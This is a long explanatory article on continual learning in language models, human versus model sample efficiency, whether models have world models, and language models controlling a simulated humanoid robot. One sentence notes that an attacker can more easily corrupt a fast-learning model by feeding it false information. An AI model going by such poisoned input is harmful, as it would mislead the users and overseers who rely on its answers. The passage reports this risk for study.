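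The study also changed self-distillation in a way that may have made it less effective. In Shenfeld and colleagues' version, the teacher is a running average of the student, so it keeps learning. This study instead used the model from the previous stage as the teacher, which ties the student more closely to its old answers.

The ranking changed when the feedback was noisy. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Reinforcement learning got worse on both past and future years, because the reward often came from luck and training reinforced the wrong answers. GEPA and ACE also did badly on future years, and GEPA mostly produced generic advice on financial analysis. Self-distillation's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, though it stayed near 50% on past ones. Each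 year had only 50 test reports, so random guessing would give scores with a standard deviation of about seven points, and chance could explain much of the rise to 62%.

The last experiment tested only two of the methods, on tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones, such as creating an email label, renaming it and then applying it. With an ACE playbook, a larger model with 32 billion weights completed 46.5% of three-step tasks, up from 32.4%. Supervised fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-weight model from zero to 40% on three-step tasks, and to 6.7% on ten-step tasks. But that model was trained to copy larger models' successful runs, so the experiment doesn't show that it could have learned as much from its own experience.

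The overall pattern is believable. Rewritten prompts adapt fast but lose earlier gains, and reinforcement learning is limited by the quality of its reward. The exact ranking probably won't carry over to frontier models. Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation works better in larger models, Lampinen expects larger models to forget less, and a stronger model would also write better prompts and playbooks.

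### Facts that a model can recite but not use

A model that repeats a new fact when asked hasn't necessarily absorbed it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a test of this difference that uses news events, changes to open-source software and the changing histories of individual users. It covers six abilities, which are easy to picture in the billing case:

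- Acquisition: the model can say which customer's subsidiaries are suing each other.
- Updating: it stops saying so once they settle.
- Reference: it knows which customer "the one with the court case" means.
- Composition: it combines the lawsuit with the company's rules on shared invoices.
- Implicit relevance: it mentions the lawsuit when someone asks it to merge duplicate accounts.
- Awareness of limits: it admits that it doesn't know how the case will end.

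ImprintBench found systematic failures in both retrieval methods and methods that train the model. *RAG or Learning?*, which uses real events in chronological order, also found that plain retrieval and several training methods performed poorly.

Implicit relevance matters most for the choice between notes and weights. The usual argument for weights is that knowledge stored there needs no search, so it can influence an answer even when nothing in the question points to it. If a trained model recalls the lawsuit only when someone asks about lawsuits, much of that advantage is lost, and a note would have taken fewer resources.

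### A different model for every customer

The training itself needn't be expensive. Each stage in the July comparison, with 500 examples and a model of 8 billion weights, took at most an hour on eight H100 chips. That would cost about $31 at the $3.85 per chip-hour that Belcak and colleagues paid. A company could afford such an update every week, but an AI developer couldn't afford weekly updates for each of a billion users.

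Running the updated models costs more because the server has to read separate weights for each user instead of one shared set. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight, so full copies for 1,000 customers would need 140 TB. Changing only a small add-on for each customer takes far less storage but leaves less room for new knowledge. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts that the first uses will be updates that many people share, such as a model that knows one company's code, documents and internal messages.

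Sharing weights creates a privacy problem. If a developer trained one model on all its customers' conversations, the model might reveal one company's lawsuit when answering another's question. Giving each company separate weights prevents that, but companies also restrict who can see some information internally. Access to a file can be limited to certain people, whereas a fact in the weights is available to anyone who uses the model. Deleting the fact is also harder than deleting a file. The surest way is to go back to a copy of the model from before it learned the fact and repeat the later training without it.

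Someone also has to decide what the model should learn from. *SPRInG* (2026), which presents a method for adapting models to individual users, notes that ordinary continual learning treats every interaction alike and can mistake a passing request for a lasting preference. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* warns that an attacker can more easily corrupt a model that learns quickly by feeding it false information.

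Updating the weights makes testing harder. Goodhart says that trust in current models depends on fixed weights, since what worked yesterday should work today. Stephanie Chan makes a related point about safety in the 2026 conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, saying that many methods of evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that doesn't change. A developer that updated a separate model for each of 1,000 customers every week would produce 52,000 versions a year.

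A system could test each version automatically and restore the previous one if the scores fell. But the tests would catch only problems somebody thought to test for. In the toy example, a test of customer B's new payment terms would pass, and customer A would still get 48 days to pay.

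## How much experience people and models need

An engineer who joins the billing team learns most of the job from a few weeks of conversations, tickets and mistakes. If a model needed thousands of times as much material to learn the same things, updating its weights for every customer would be of little use, even if a developer could do it safely. A learner is more sample efficient if it needs less data to reach a given level of skill. Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that people are far more sample efficient than models, and that making models bigger won't close the gap.

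Patel thinks models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and doubts that they learn much more from each example than earlier models did. For each skill, AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write sample answers, marking schemes and explanations. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Patel also points out that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and attributes the small gap to data, which rivals can copy by querying a model. The gap is weaker evidence, since open developers such as DeepSeek also invent new techniques.

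### Where the million comes from

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words,

or about 200 million tokens if each word counts as one. The essay's figure for frontier models is tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times a person's total, and it takes 200 trillion to reach a million times, so "close to a million fold" describes the upper part of the range. The 45 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for its latest Flash model are 225,000 times a person's total.

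Other estimates of human experience are similar. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts it at about 100 million words by age 13, with a range of 50 to 200 million. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of 350 million by college age. Using a different estimate changes the ratio by a factor of a few at most.

A bigger weakness is that the ratio compares how much data each learner received, not how much each needed to learn the same skill. DeepSeek's 45 trillion tokens cover far more subjects than anyone could study in a lifetime. For any single skill, the gap is probably smaller, though nobody knows by how much.

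### What an infinitely large model would save

Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps a model the size of a brain would learn as efficiently as a person. Patel puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses and frontier models at roughly 5 trillion weights. The essay tests the idea with the Chinchilla law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 to the results of more than 400 training runs:

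loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data.

The computation for training grows in proportion to *N* × *D*, so a developer with a fixed budget can add weights only by using fewer tokens. At the best split, a small shift in either direction makes no difference to the loss. Raising *N* by 1% lowers the size term by about α%, and cutting *D* by 1% raises the data term by about β%, so at that point

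α × *A*/*N*^α = β × *B*/*D*^β.

With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the size term is 0.28/0.34 = 0.82 times the data term, and together they come to 1.82 times the data term. In an infinitely large model the size term disappears, so the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the loss. Since the data term is proportional to 1/*D*^β, the number of tokens can fall by a factor of

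(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

Patel rounds this to ten. A model with 20 times as many weights, about the size of a brain on these figures, would need about 4.5 times less data. Either reduction is tiny compared with a gap of 50,000 times or more.

The constants are from 2022, and the original fit was faulty. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed much of the data from a published chart and found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published values worse. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refitted the 2022 results and got a higher β.

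Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the formula, which treats size and data as independent, becomes less accurate when a model has far too many or far too few weights for its data. An infinitely large model is the extreme case of too many. They fixed this by raising the sum of the two terms to a power, which makes the benefit of extra weights depend on the amount of data. The power cancels out of the calculation above, so the saving follows from the new α and β in the same way.

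| Fit | α | β | Data saving with infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1× |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.351 | 0.459 | 6.2× |
| Videau and colleagues, earlier runs, old formula | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14× |
| The same runs, new formula | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7× |
| Videau and colleagues, Meta's runs, old formula | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1× |
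| The same runs, new formula | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7× |

The new formula predicts both sets of runs better and gives the smaller saving each time. Later fits therefore support the essay's conclusion about size. But the largest model in these newer data had 25 billion weights, and all the fits describe ordinary training. Gwern Branwen (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, suggests that brains may learn differently, as enormous networks that take large steps on a small amount of varied data, and so generalise well but memorise poorly. Branwen rates the proposal "unlikely", and testing it would require models with trillions of weights.

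Loss is also an odd measure for comparing models with people. Branwen notes that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do. A learner could therefore match human abilities without matching a frontier model's loss, and we can't use the formula to estimate how much data that would take.

### Getting more from the same text

Developers had little reason to use data sparingly while fresh text was plentiful. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* how well a model could do with 200 million tokens, about a human childhood's worth, and unlimited computation. The usual remedies, more passes through the text and more weights, soon made the models worse because they memorised the text. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

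A penalty on large weights, up to 30 times as strong as usual, fixed this. The loss then fell steadily towards 3.43 as the models grew. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the limit to 3.27. Kim and colleagues estimate that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the averaged models if their size and number were unlimited.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further with half as much text. They saved many versions of a model during hundreds of passes through 100 million tokens, trained later versions partly to imitate earlier ones, and combined their predictions. The combined predictions matched the loss of a standard model given about 12.9 times as much text, and their accuracy on three sets of questions corresponded to a 16-fold saving. The model had 1.8 billion weights, already about 360 times as many as the Chinchilla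 rule of thumb (20 tokens per weight) suggests for so little text. This gain therefore overlaps with the 8.5-fold saving from size, so multiplying the two would count some of it twice.

*IMU-1* (2026) reports a larger figure. Its small model averaged 0.574 across a set of benchmarks, close to the 0.586 of a similar model trained on 56 times as many tokens. But the other model had about 360 million weights and was trained on roughly 4 trillion tokens, more than 500 times what the rule of thumb recommends, so much of that text probably added little.

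Investors are funding attempts to reduce the data models need even further. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that Flapping Airplanes, which thinks people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than models, has raised $180 million. Core Automation, founded by a former OpenAI researcher, aims to build models that need 100 times less data. That would cut DeepSeek's 45 trillion tokens to 450 billion, still more than 2,000 times a person's total.

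### Evolution and childhood

One reply to the million-fold figure is that evolution did much of a person's training before birth. Patel objects that the genome is too small to hold the result. The essay gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, but three billion base pairs with four possibilities each carry at most 750 megabytes, which strengthens the objection. By comparison, a model with 5 trillion weights takes up 10 terabytes at two bytes per weight.

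A small amount of information can still save a lot of learning if it sets up the right drives and learning rules, which is roughly the role Patel gives to evolution. In an artificial example, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on 160 million tokens of patterns generated by simple rules on a grid, with no words. The model then learned ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as without this training. The patterns helped more than initial training on ten times as many tokens of web text.

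Childhood counts as earlier training too. When Dubey and colleagues (2018) disguised the ladders, monsters and other familiar objects in a simple video game, players took more than twenty minutes to finish it instead of under two. Similarly, a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent 16 years learning how objects and people move.

Patel says that even counting those 16 years, a teenager has had a thousand to ten thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla needed for their self-driving cars. Mileage allows a rough check. Tesla's customers have driven about ten billion miles with its system. At 30 miles an hour, that would take 333 million hours, or 3,600 times as long as a 16-year-old has been awake. Waymo's 200 million miles would take only about 70 times as long, though Waymo also trains in simulation.

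Part of the difference may be due to the driving model's size, since it has to fit on the car's computer and smaller models need more data. Childhood experience also explains some of the gap, but no known method could give a model 16 years of general experience and then teach it to drive in 20 hours.

### What the eyes take in

A count of words leaves out nearly everything a child perceives. In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that the two million fibres in a child's optic nerves each carry 10 bytes per second. Over 16,000 waking hours, or about four years, that comes to

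2,000,000 × 10 × 16,000 × 3,600 bytes ≈ 1,150 terabytes.

Ten trillion tokens of text, at two bytes each, take up 20 terabytes, so the child's eyes would have taken in 57 times as much data.

The rate is probably too high. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest about 10 bits per second for each fibre rather than 10 bytes. Both eyes also see mostly the same things, and if the second eye adds only 20% to the first, the total falls to 86 terabytes. That is close to the 90 terabytes that DeepSeek's 45 trillion tokens take up, so LeCun is still right that a four-year-old has received about as much raw data as a large text corpus contains.

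But Branwen considers the raw rate meaningless because most of what people see is extremely repetitive and predictable, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen. Counting experience in the tokens a video model would use gives a smaller total. Eighteen years contain about 378 million waking seconds. At 70 to 500 tokens per second, that is 26 to 190 billion tokens, which agrees with Patel's estimate of tens to hundreds of billions. By this count, DeepSeek's corpus is only about 240 to 1,700 times as large as a person's experience, instead of 225,000 times.

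Patel and Branwen both doubt that people's intelligence comes from all this sensory data. Vision supplies nearly all of it, yet blind people are as intelligent as anyone else. Branwen claims more narrowly that blind or deaf people's fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, is often normal even when they do worse on language tasks. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language. This is doubtful for deaf children who grow up among signers, since they also have conversations all day.

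Blind children learn language, which is strong evidence against measuring experience in bits, but it doesn't show that perception is unimportant. A blind child still touches things, moves around and hears people name what the child is holding. Touch, movement and hearing carry few bits compared with vision, but they may supply much of what a child needs to learn what words mean.

Children can also choose what to explore and ask about. Branwen says this could in theory explain the whole gap, but doubts that it does because children often choose badly. They may watch one video hundreds of times. Branwen spent weeks as a child running Mario into the first pit to hear the sound effect.

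### Models with a child's share of words

Researchers can test some of these explanations by giving models about as much language as children get. *Baby Scale* (2026) reports on models trained on the language that individual children heard. Even at this scale, more data improved the models' grammar, but it helped their grasp of meaning and their knowledge of the world much less. This fits the view that children learn much of what words mean from sources other than language, although small models may also be worse at learning meaning for other reasons.

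How much text a model needs to learn grammar depends on which examples the text contains. *Reading Without a Reader* tested how well a model with 160 million weights could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The model's accuracy rose from 48%, about what guessing would give, to 74% after 300 billion tokens. But *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 124 million weights trained on only 100 million tokens, with the data changed slightly to help it learn particular constructions. On one test of how words such as "herself" refer back to other words, this model scored 78.9%, while Llama-3 70B, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6%.

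The comparison favours the small model, because the researchers chose its data with such tests in mind. But it still shows that a model can see trillions of tokens without learning a rule that a few suitable examples would teach. So some of the apparent inefficiency comes from what the text contains rather than from how the model learns.

Other evidence suggests that children and models also learn differently. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) finds that children learn more words from each additional unit of language than from the one before. Models don't speed up in this way, even when they are trained on speech addressed to children. The gap widens as the child learns, so no fixed multiplier can describe it. The children's acceleration also resembles the cumulative learning that Lampinen considers unsolved.

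### Comparing people with trained models

Another objection is that the gap is real but the essay measures the wrong kind of learning. Training is a slow outer loop that developers run once, and the trained model can then learn quickly in an inner loop, from the text in its context window. On this view, the fair comparison is between an educated adult and a trained model when both meet something new.

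By that standard, models do well. Gemini 1.5 Pro translated Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials, and GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as the human baseline in unfamiliar games. Branwen finds that neural networks look about as sample-efficient as people or animals in narrow, like-for-like tests, including one that compared a vision model with chicks raised in virtual reality.

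The essay's best answer is about skills that developers add after general training. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn a new programming language, but Patel thinks a trained model does. Both sides can be right, because a model can often use an unfamiliar language with the manual in its context window but still need a great deal of training to use the language reliably without the manual.

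Reinforcement learning is one reason the second kind of learning needs so much experience. If the only feedback on an attempt is whether it succeeded, the model gets at most one bit of information from it, however long the attempt was. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that on long chains of reasoning this may come to less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Longer tasks provide even less information per token. In one of its tests, the evaluation group METR let OpenAI's o3 model use about 16 million tokens on each task, and a single pass or fail at the end would still provide at most one bit.

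Patel concedes that this inefficiency hardly matters commercially for common skills, because a developer can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. If it cost $100 million to teach a model to prepare invoices and customers used the skill a billion times, the training would add ten cents to the cost of each use. But a developer can't spread the cost of teaching a model why the billing team keeps two particular accounts separate, because only that team needs to know.

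### Learning from one week

At Epoch AI's rate of 100,000 tokens a day for reading and thinking, a five-day week comes to 500,000 tokens. That fits in a million-token window, so during that week a model can rely on in-context learning, where it compares well with people. The sample-efficiency gap appears when the model has to store in its weights what it learned.

Models need much less text to learn facts than to gain general ability. Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model about recent disasters from articles totalling about 200,000 tokens, or two days of work at Epoch's rate. When Kim and colleagues used their data-saving methods to train an existing model further in mathematics, it did better with 4 billion tokens than it had with 73 billion under the usual method. Even 4 billion tokens equals 8,000 weeks of work. A team's habits are much narrower than mathematics and should take less text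 to learn, but nobody has measured how much less.

The form of the feedback matters as much as the amount. If a model finishes 50 tasks in a week and learns only whether each one succeeded, it gets at most 50 bits of information, about as much as three tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 128,000. One sentence from a colleague explaining what went wrong can contain more. So methods that learn from explanations are more likely to work with a week's data than reinforcement learning from pass or fail alone.

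A model can also use extra computation to make up for some of the missing data, by going over the record of the week many times and writing itself practice questions about it. This helps it learn what the record contains, but can't add evidence that the record lacks. If the model saw only three false alarms, all on a Monday, a thousand practice questions about them could teach it to ignore alarms on Mondays.

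## Whether language models lack a world model

An engineer who saw three false alarms, all on Mondays, would probably look for a cause before deciding to ignore them. If the engineer finds that a large backup slows the servers every Monday, they can predict that moving it to Tuesday will move the false alarms too. People can make such predictions because they have a world model, an internal model of how an environment works that predicts what will happen, including the effects of actions. Some researchers think language models lack one and that more context won't make up for it.

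A world model is knowledge of how things work in general, such as the fact that backups slow the servers. The world state is what is true right now in one particular situation, such as the fact that tonight's backup is still running. An experienced engineer on the first day of a new job has a good world model but knows almost nothing about the world state.

### One name for three things

In reinforcement learning, "world model" usually means a model that predicts what follows an action. Researchers who study how networks work internally often use the term for a representation of the current state. For instance, a network that reads a list of chess moves might represent where the pieces are, whether or not it can predict what a move will lead to. In the AI industry, a world model is often a system trained to generate or predict video, such as OpenAI's Sora. Such a system may continue a clip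 convincingly without being able to predict what would have happened if someone in it had acted differently.

People often mean different things by "world model". In September 2025, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, debated this with Patel in *Richard Sutton*. Patel said that language models have the best world models in AI so far, meaning the knowledge they seem to need to predict so much text. Sutton's reply, which could also be true, was that a world model would let them predict what will happen, whereas they can only predict what a person would say.

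Researchers who run experiments also define "world model" differently. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a predictor of what follows each action, and says that a representation of the state alone doesn't count. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a set of possible states and a rule that assigns each input to one of them. So evidence that a network keeps track of a game board doesn't answer Sutton, and a robot dropping a plate doesn't show that the model controlling it doesn't represent where the plate is.

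### Predicting leaves and predicting people

Yann LeCun, also a Turing Award winner and the founder of AMI Labs, thinks text is easier for AI to handle than the physical world. According to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he said in October that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, though teenagers learn to drive in hours. On this view, language models do well at programming and mathematics because those are predictable, while most of what happens in the physical world is not.

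The technical argument is that a model can't predict video the way it predicts text. A language model can give a probability to each of the 128,000 or so tokens that might come next. A model can't do this for every possible next frame of a video, because even a small picture of 224 by 224 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, can take 2^1,204,224 different forms. If the model instead outputs a single frame, and training penalises the squared difference from the real one, its best guess is an average of the possible futures. If a leaf may blow left or right, for example, the predicted frame shows two faint leaves.

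Most of this detail doesn't matter anyway. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate the other cars but not the position of every leaf beside the road. LeCun (2025) therefore proposes a design called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), which doesn't predict the frame at all. One network turns the present frame *x* into a shorter list of numbers *s*(*x*), and another predicts the list for the next frame *y*, given an action *a*. Put simply, a generative model and a JEPA differ in what training tries to make small:

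generative: ‖*y* − *f*(*x*, *a*)‖²  JEPA: ‖*s*(*y*) − *p*(*s*(*x*), *a*)‖².

If the leaves are unpredictable, the network can learn to omit them from *s*. But it could also make every prediction perfect by omitting everything, so JEPAs need an extra rule that forces *s* to carry information.

LeCun's claim in his slides that generative designs "DO NOT Work for Images and video" is too strong. Current video generators avoid the faint leaves by producing one plausible future at a time rather than an average. But they still use computation on every leaf, much as an agent watching a desktop uses tokens on unchanged frames.

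Sutton's objection would apply even to a model with perfect vision. Language models learn from examples of what a person did or said in some situation, so they learn to imitate people, who have world models of their own. An animal learns by predicting what will follow from its action, seeing what happens, and adjusting. Sutton says that a language model in conversation doesn't predict the reply, can't be surprised by it, and won't change after an unexpected event. It also has no goal in the outside world, and without a goal no action is better than another.

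### What a ledger requires

The opposing argument is that predicting text well requires modelling what the text describes. Suppose a page from a ledger says that a customer owed $400, paid $150, bought goods for $90 and returned half of them. To give the next figure a high probability, a model has to work out that the customer now owes $295. It could memorise a few such pages, but training data contains millions, with different sums, and the most efficient way to predict them all is to keep track of the debt.

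Text records events as well as opinions. Computer logs show commands and what the machine did in response, so a model trained on them has to predict consequences. Sutton's distinction between predicting what a person would say and predicting what will happen is even weaker in an office, where much of what happens is people writing things. If an agent asks a customer to accept new payment terms, the consequence it needs to predict is the customer's reply, and Sutton grants that models can predict what a person would say.

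Patel pointed out that developers can also give a language model goals through reinforcement learning, as they did for the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics involves computing consequences from assumptions, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. Developers have since trained models extensively on tasks that use tools, where a model can learn from real consequences, such as whether a program runs. But this training usually rewards the final result without requiring the model to predict what each tool will return, so it only partly meets Sutton's demand.

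Sutton's remark about surprise looks wrong for models that work with a record of what has happened. ARC Prize found that in one of its unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra wrote one program that modeled the rules and another that compared the first program's predictions with what happened on the screen. It learned from the differences while its weights stayed the same. The objection still holds in that the lesson is lost unless something stores it, but this is the problem of continual learning and doesn't show that the model can't predict.

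### A board, a city and a solar system

Researchers have tried to settle the question by training small networks on simple worlds whose rules are fully known. In the best-known experiment, published in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which each move can turn over several of the opponent's discs. The training data included no board or rules, but the model learned to continue games with legal moves almost every time.

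The researchers then trained a second network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the numbers inside the transformer. The probe was usually right, so the transformer held a description of the board that nobody had given it. To find out whether the transformer used this description, the researchers altered the internal numbers as though a disc had changed colour. The transformer then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

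This is good evidence of a state representation, though probe results can be misleading. Later work found that the network records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Probes give different results for the two descriptions. Vafa and colleagues note that when a probe can find several descriptions in one network, it can't show which of them the network relies on. The intervention in the Othello experiment partly addresses this problem.

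*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that legal moves are poor evidence of a world model. Its example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full, which almost never happens until near the end. A program that picks columns at random therefore makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping any record of the board.

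A better test checks continuations several moves long. A model should allow the same continuations after any two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. If the sequences lead to different positions, some continuation must be legal after only one of them, and the model should allow it only there. That continuation can be long, so a test of single moves can miss it.

Vafa and colleagues applied this idea to Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way stretches of street. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, turned routes between them into directions such as "east, north", and trained transformers to predict the next turn. The models' predicted turns were valid nearly 100% of the time. The models usually found the shortest route between two points, and a probe suggested that they tracked the taxi's position.

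Yet the models failed the tests of continuations. The map reconstructed from a model's directions had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. In a practical test, the models' directions failed when a detour forced them off the planned route, although a driver who knows the city can recover from one.

The training routes may be part of the cause. Some models learned only from shortest paths, which never show what to do after a wrong turn, so those models could score almost perfectly without learning how the streets fit together. Similarly, a billing agent that has seen a thousand ordinary account mergers may handle the next one flawlessly but mishandle a customer who keeps two accounts on purpose.

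The experiment from 2025 tested whether a model can use what it has learned for a different purpose. Johannes Kepler accurately described the paths of the planets in the seventeenth century, but Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained them and applied to much else. Vafa and colleagues simulated planets moving around suns, trained a transformer on the positions, and found that it could predict orbits accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to give the force on a planet at each point. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples, because the force follows from what it has already learned.

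The model predicted the forces poorly, and when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a different nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems. They concluded that the model had learned a collection of shortcuts for predicting positions. A lack of training data is unlikely to explain the failure. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates it and reports that forces didn't emerge even in a transformer the size of GPT-2 trained on as many as 20 billion tokens.

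The method behind this test works for any world with known states. For Othello, the researchers gave every board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained each model on a few of them and looked at how it labelled the rest. A model that represents the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same position, and often different labels to games that reach different positions. Instead, the models tended to give the same label to positions that allowed the same next moves, because they had learned only the distinctions that their training task rewarded.

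The orbit result is weaker evidence against a world model than it may sound. The simulated planets didn't pull on one another, so each followed a simple closed path, and Kepler predicted such paths without knowing about forces. The training didn't require the model to find Newton's law. All these networks were also small and trained on one kind of sequence. A large language model is trained on text about gravity in many contexts and on thousands of tasks that use it, which should push it towards knowledge it can reuse. Although the experiments don't show that it has such knowledge, they show that accurate prediction isn't proof of it and that changing the task or blocking a road is a better test.

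### What a capable agent must contain

Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent performs well on a wide enough range of goals, its behaviour must contain a world model, whatever the agent's design. An outsider can extract this model by watching the agent's choices.

In the proof, the agent chooses between carefully selected goals. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a door, and the agent can aim to open it either more than *k* times in ten pulls or at most *k* times. Its first move reveals which goal it has picked. If the lever works 70% of the time, the chance of more than six openings is 65% and the chance of more than seven is 38%. A perfect agent therefore picks "more than" when *k* is six and "at most" when *k* is seven. From these choices, an observer who has never seen the door can infer that the lever works about 70% of the time. Repeating this for every action in every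 state gives a complete table of how likely each outcome is.

Real agents make mistakes, so the table is approximate. Let *P* be the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. Let *n* be the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error in the extracted probability is at most

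√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For an event with a 50% chance and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 24 percentage points if the agent handles goals of 11 steps, and 7 percentage points if it handles goals of 101 steps. An agent that reliably achieves long goals must therefore know its world well, but it need not know about rare events. If the true probability is 1%, the maximum error at 101 steps is 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the probability itself.

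The proof makes several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other.
- What happens next depends only on the present state and the action, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions to choose from, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- It performs well on goals that take more than one step.

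The last assumption is essential, because Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. They tested the theorem on simulated agents in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, which violates the assumptions, but the extracted model was still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

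A follow-up paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they see only in part. It also shows that the extraction fails if every state looks the same to the agent. The agent's best behaviour then doesn't depend on the probabilities, so nobody can recover them from what it does.

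The theorem supports LeCun's view that a general agent needs a world model, and Richens and colleagues see it as a reason to build systems with explicit ones. But it holds for any design and any training, so it gives no reason to think that a network trained on text can't acquire a world model, which weakens the other half of LeCun's position. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent doesn't need one, because the world is its own best model and the agent can simply look again. The theorem implies that looking again isn't enough for an agent that must achieve long goals of many kinds.

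We can't use the theorem to prove that today's language models have a world model of an office. Nobody has measured their failure rate over all the goals an employee might have. An office also breaks the theorem's assumptions, since agents see very little of it and its rules change. And the theorem shows only that the information is in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. Similarly, a phone book sorted by surname contains the name of whoever lives at number 12, but it's hard to find by address.

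### Language models in a robot's body

If language models had no world model in Sutton's sense, they should be bad at controlling a body, because every command has a physical consequence. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which nine current models each had to control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks ranged from playing a melody on a toy piano to loading a washing machine.

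Each model practised every task five times, in a different scene each time, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task ten times in new rooms, with different lighting, layouts and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

Success varied widely by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package in every attempt. Astra also succeeded in every attempt at playing the piano, using an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. These four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes, so it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the nine models put a total of five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

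In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong explains that the models wrote code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. That division of labour still seems necessary. Anthropic reported in July that models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller.

Grasping was the persistent problem. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, it did so by squeezing the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. In a separate trial, seven of the nine models, including Astra, broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile.

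The models in the broken-dishes test could all explain that fragile dishes break when a robot grips them too hard. This is knowledge of how the world works, but it is too coarse to predict what a particular command to particular fingers will do. The result fits LeCun's view that language is the easy part. However, the test scores only the outcome, not whether the model can predict the grip force beforehand, so a model that predicted it correctly but couldn't control the hand would fail in the same way.

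Some of the difficulty certainly lies in the controls. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by the group Robocurve in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With new tools that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10 and took 4 minutes. Both versions used the same model, so any world model it had was unchanged.

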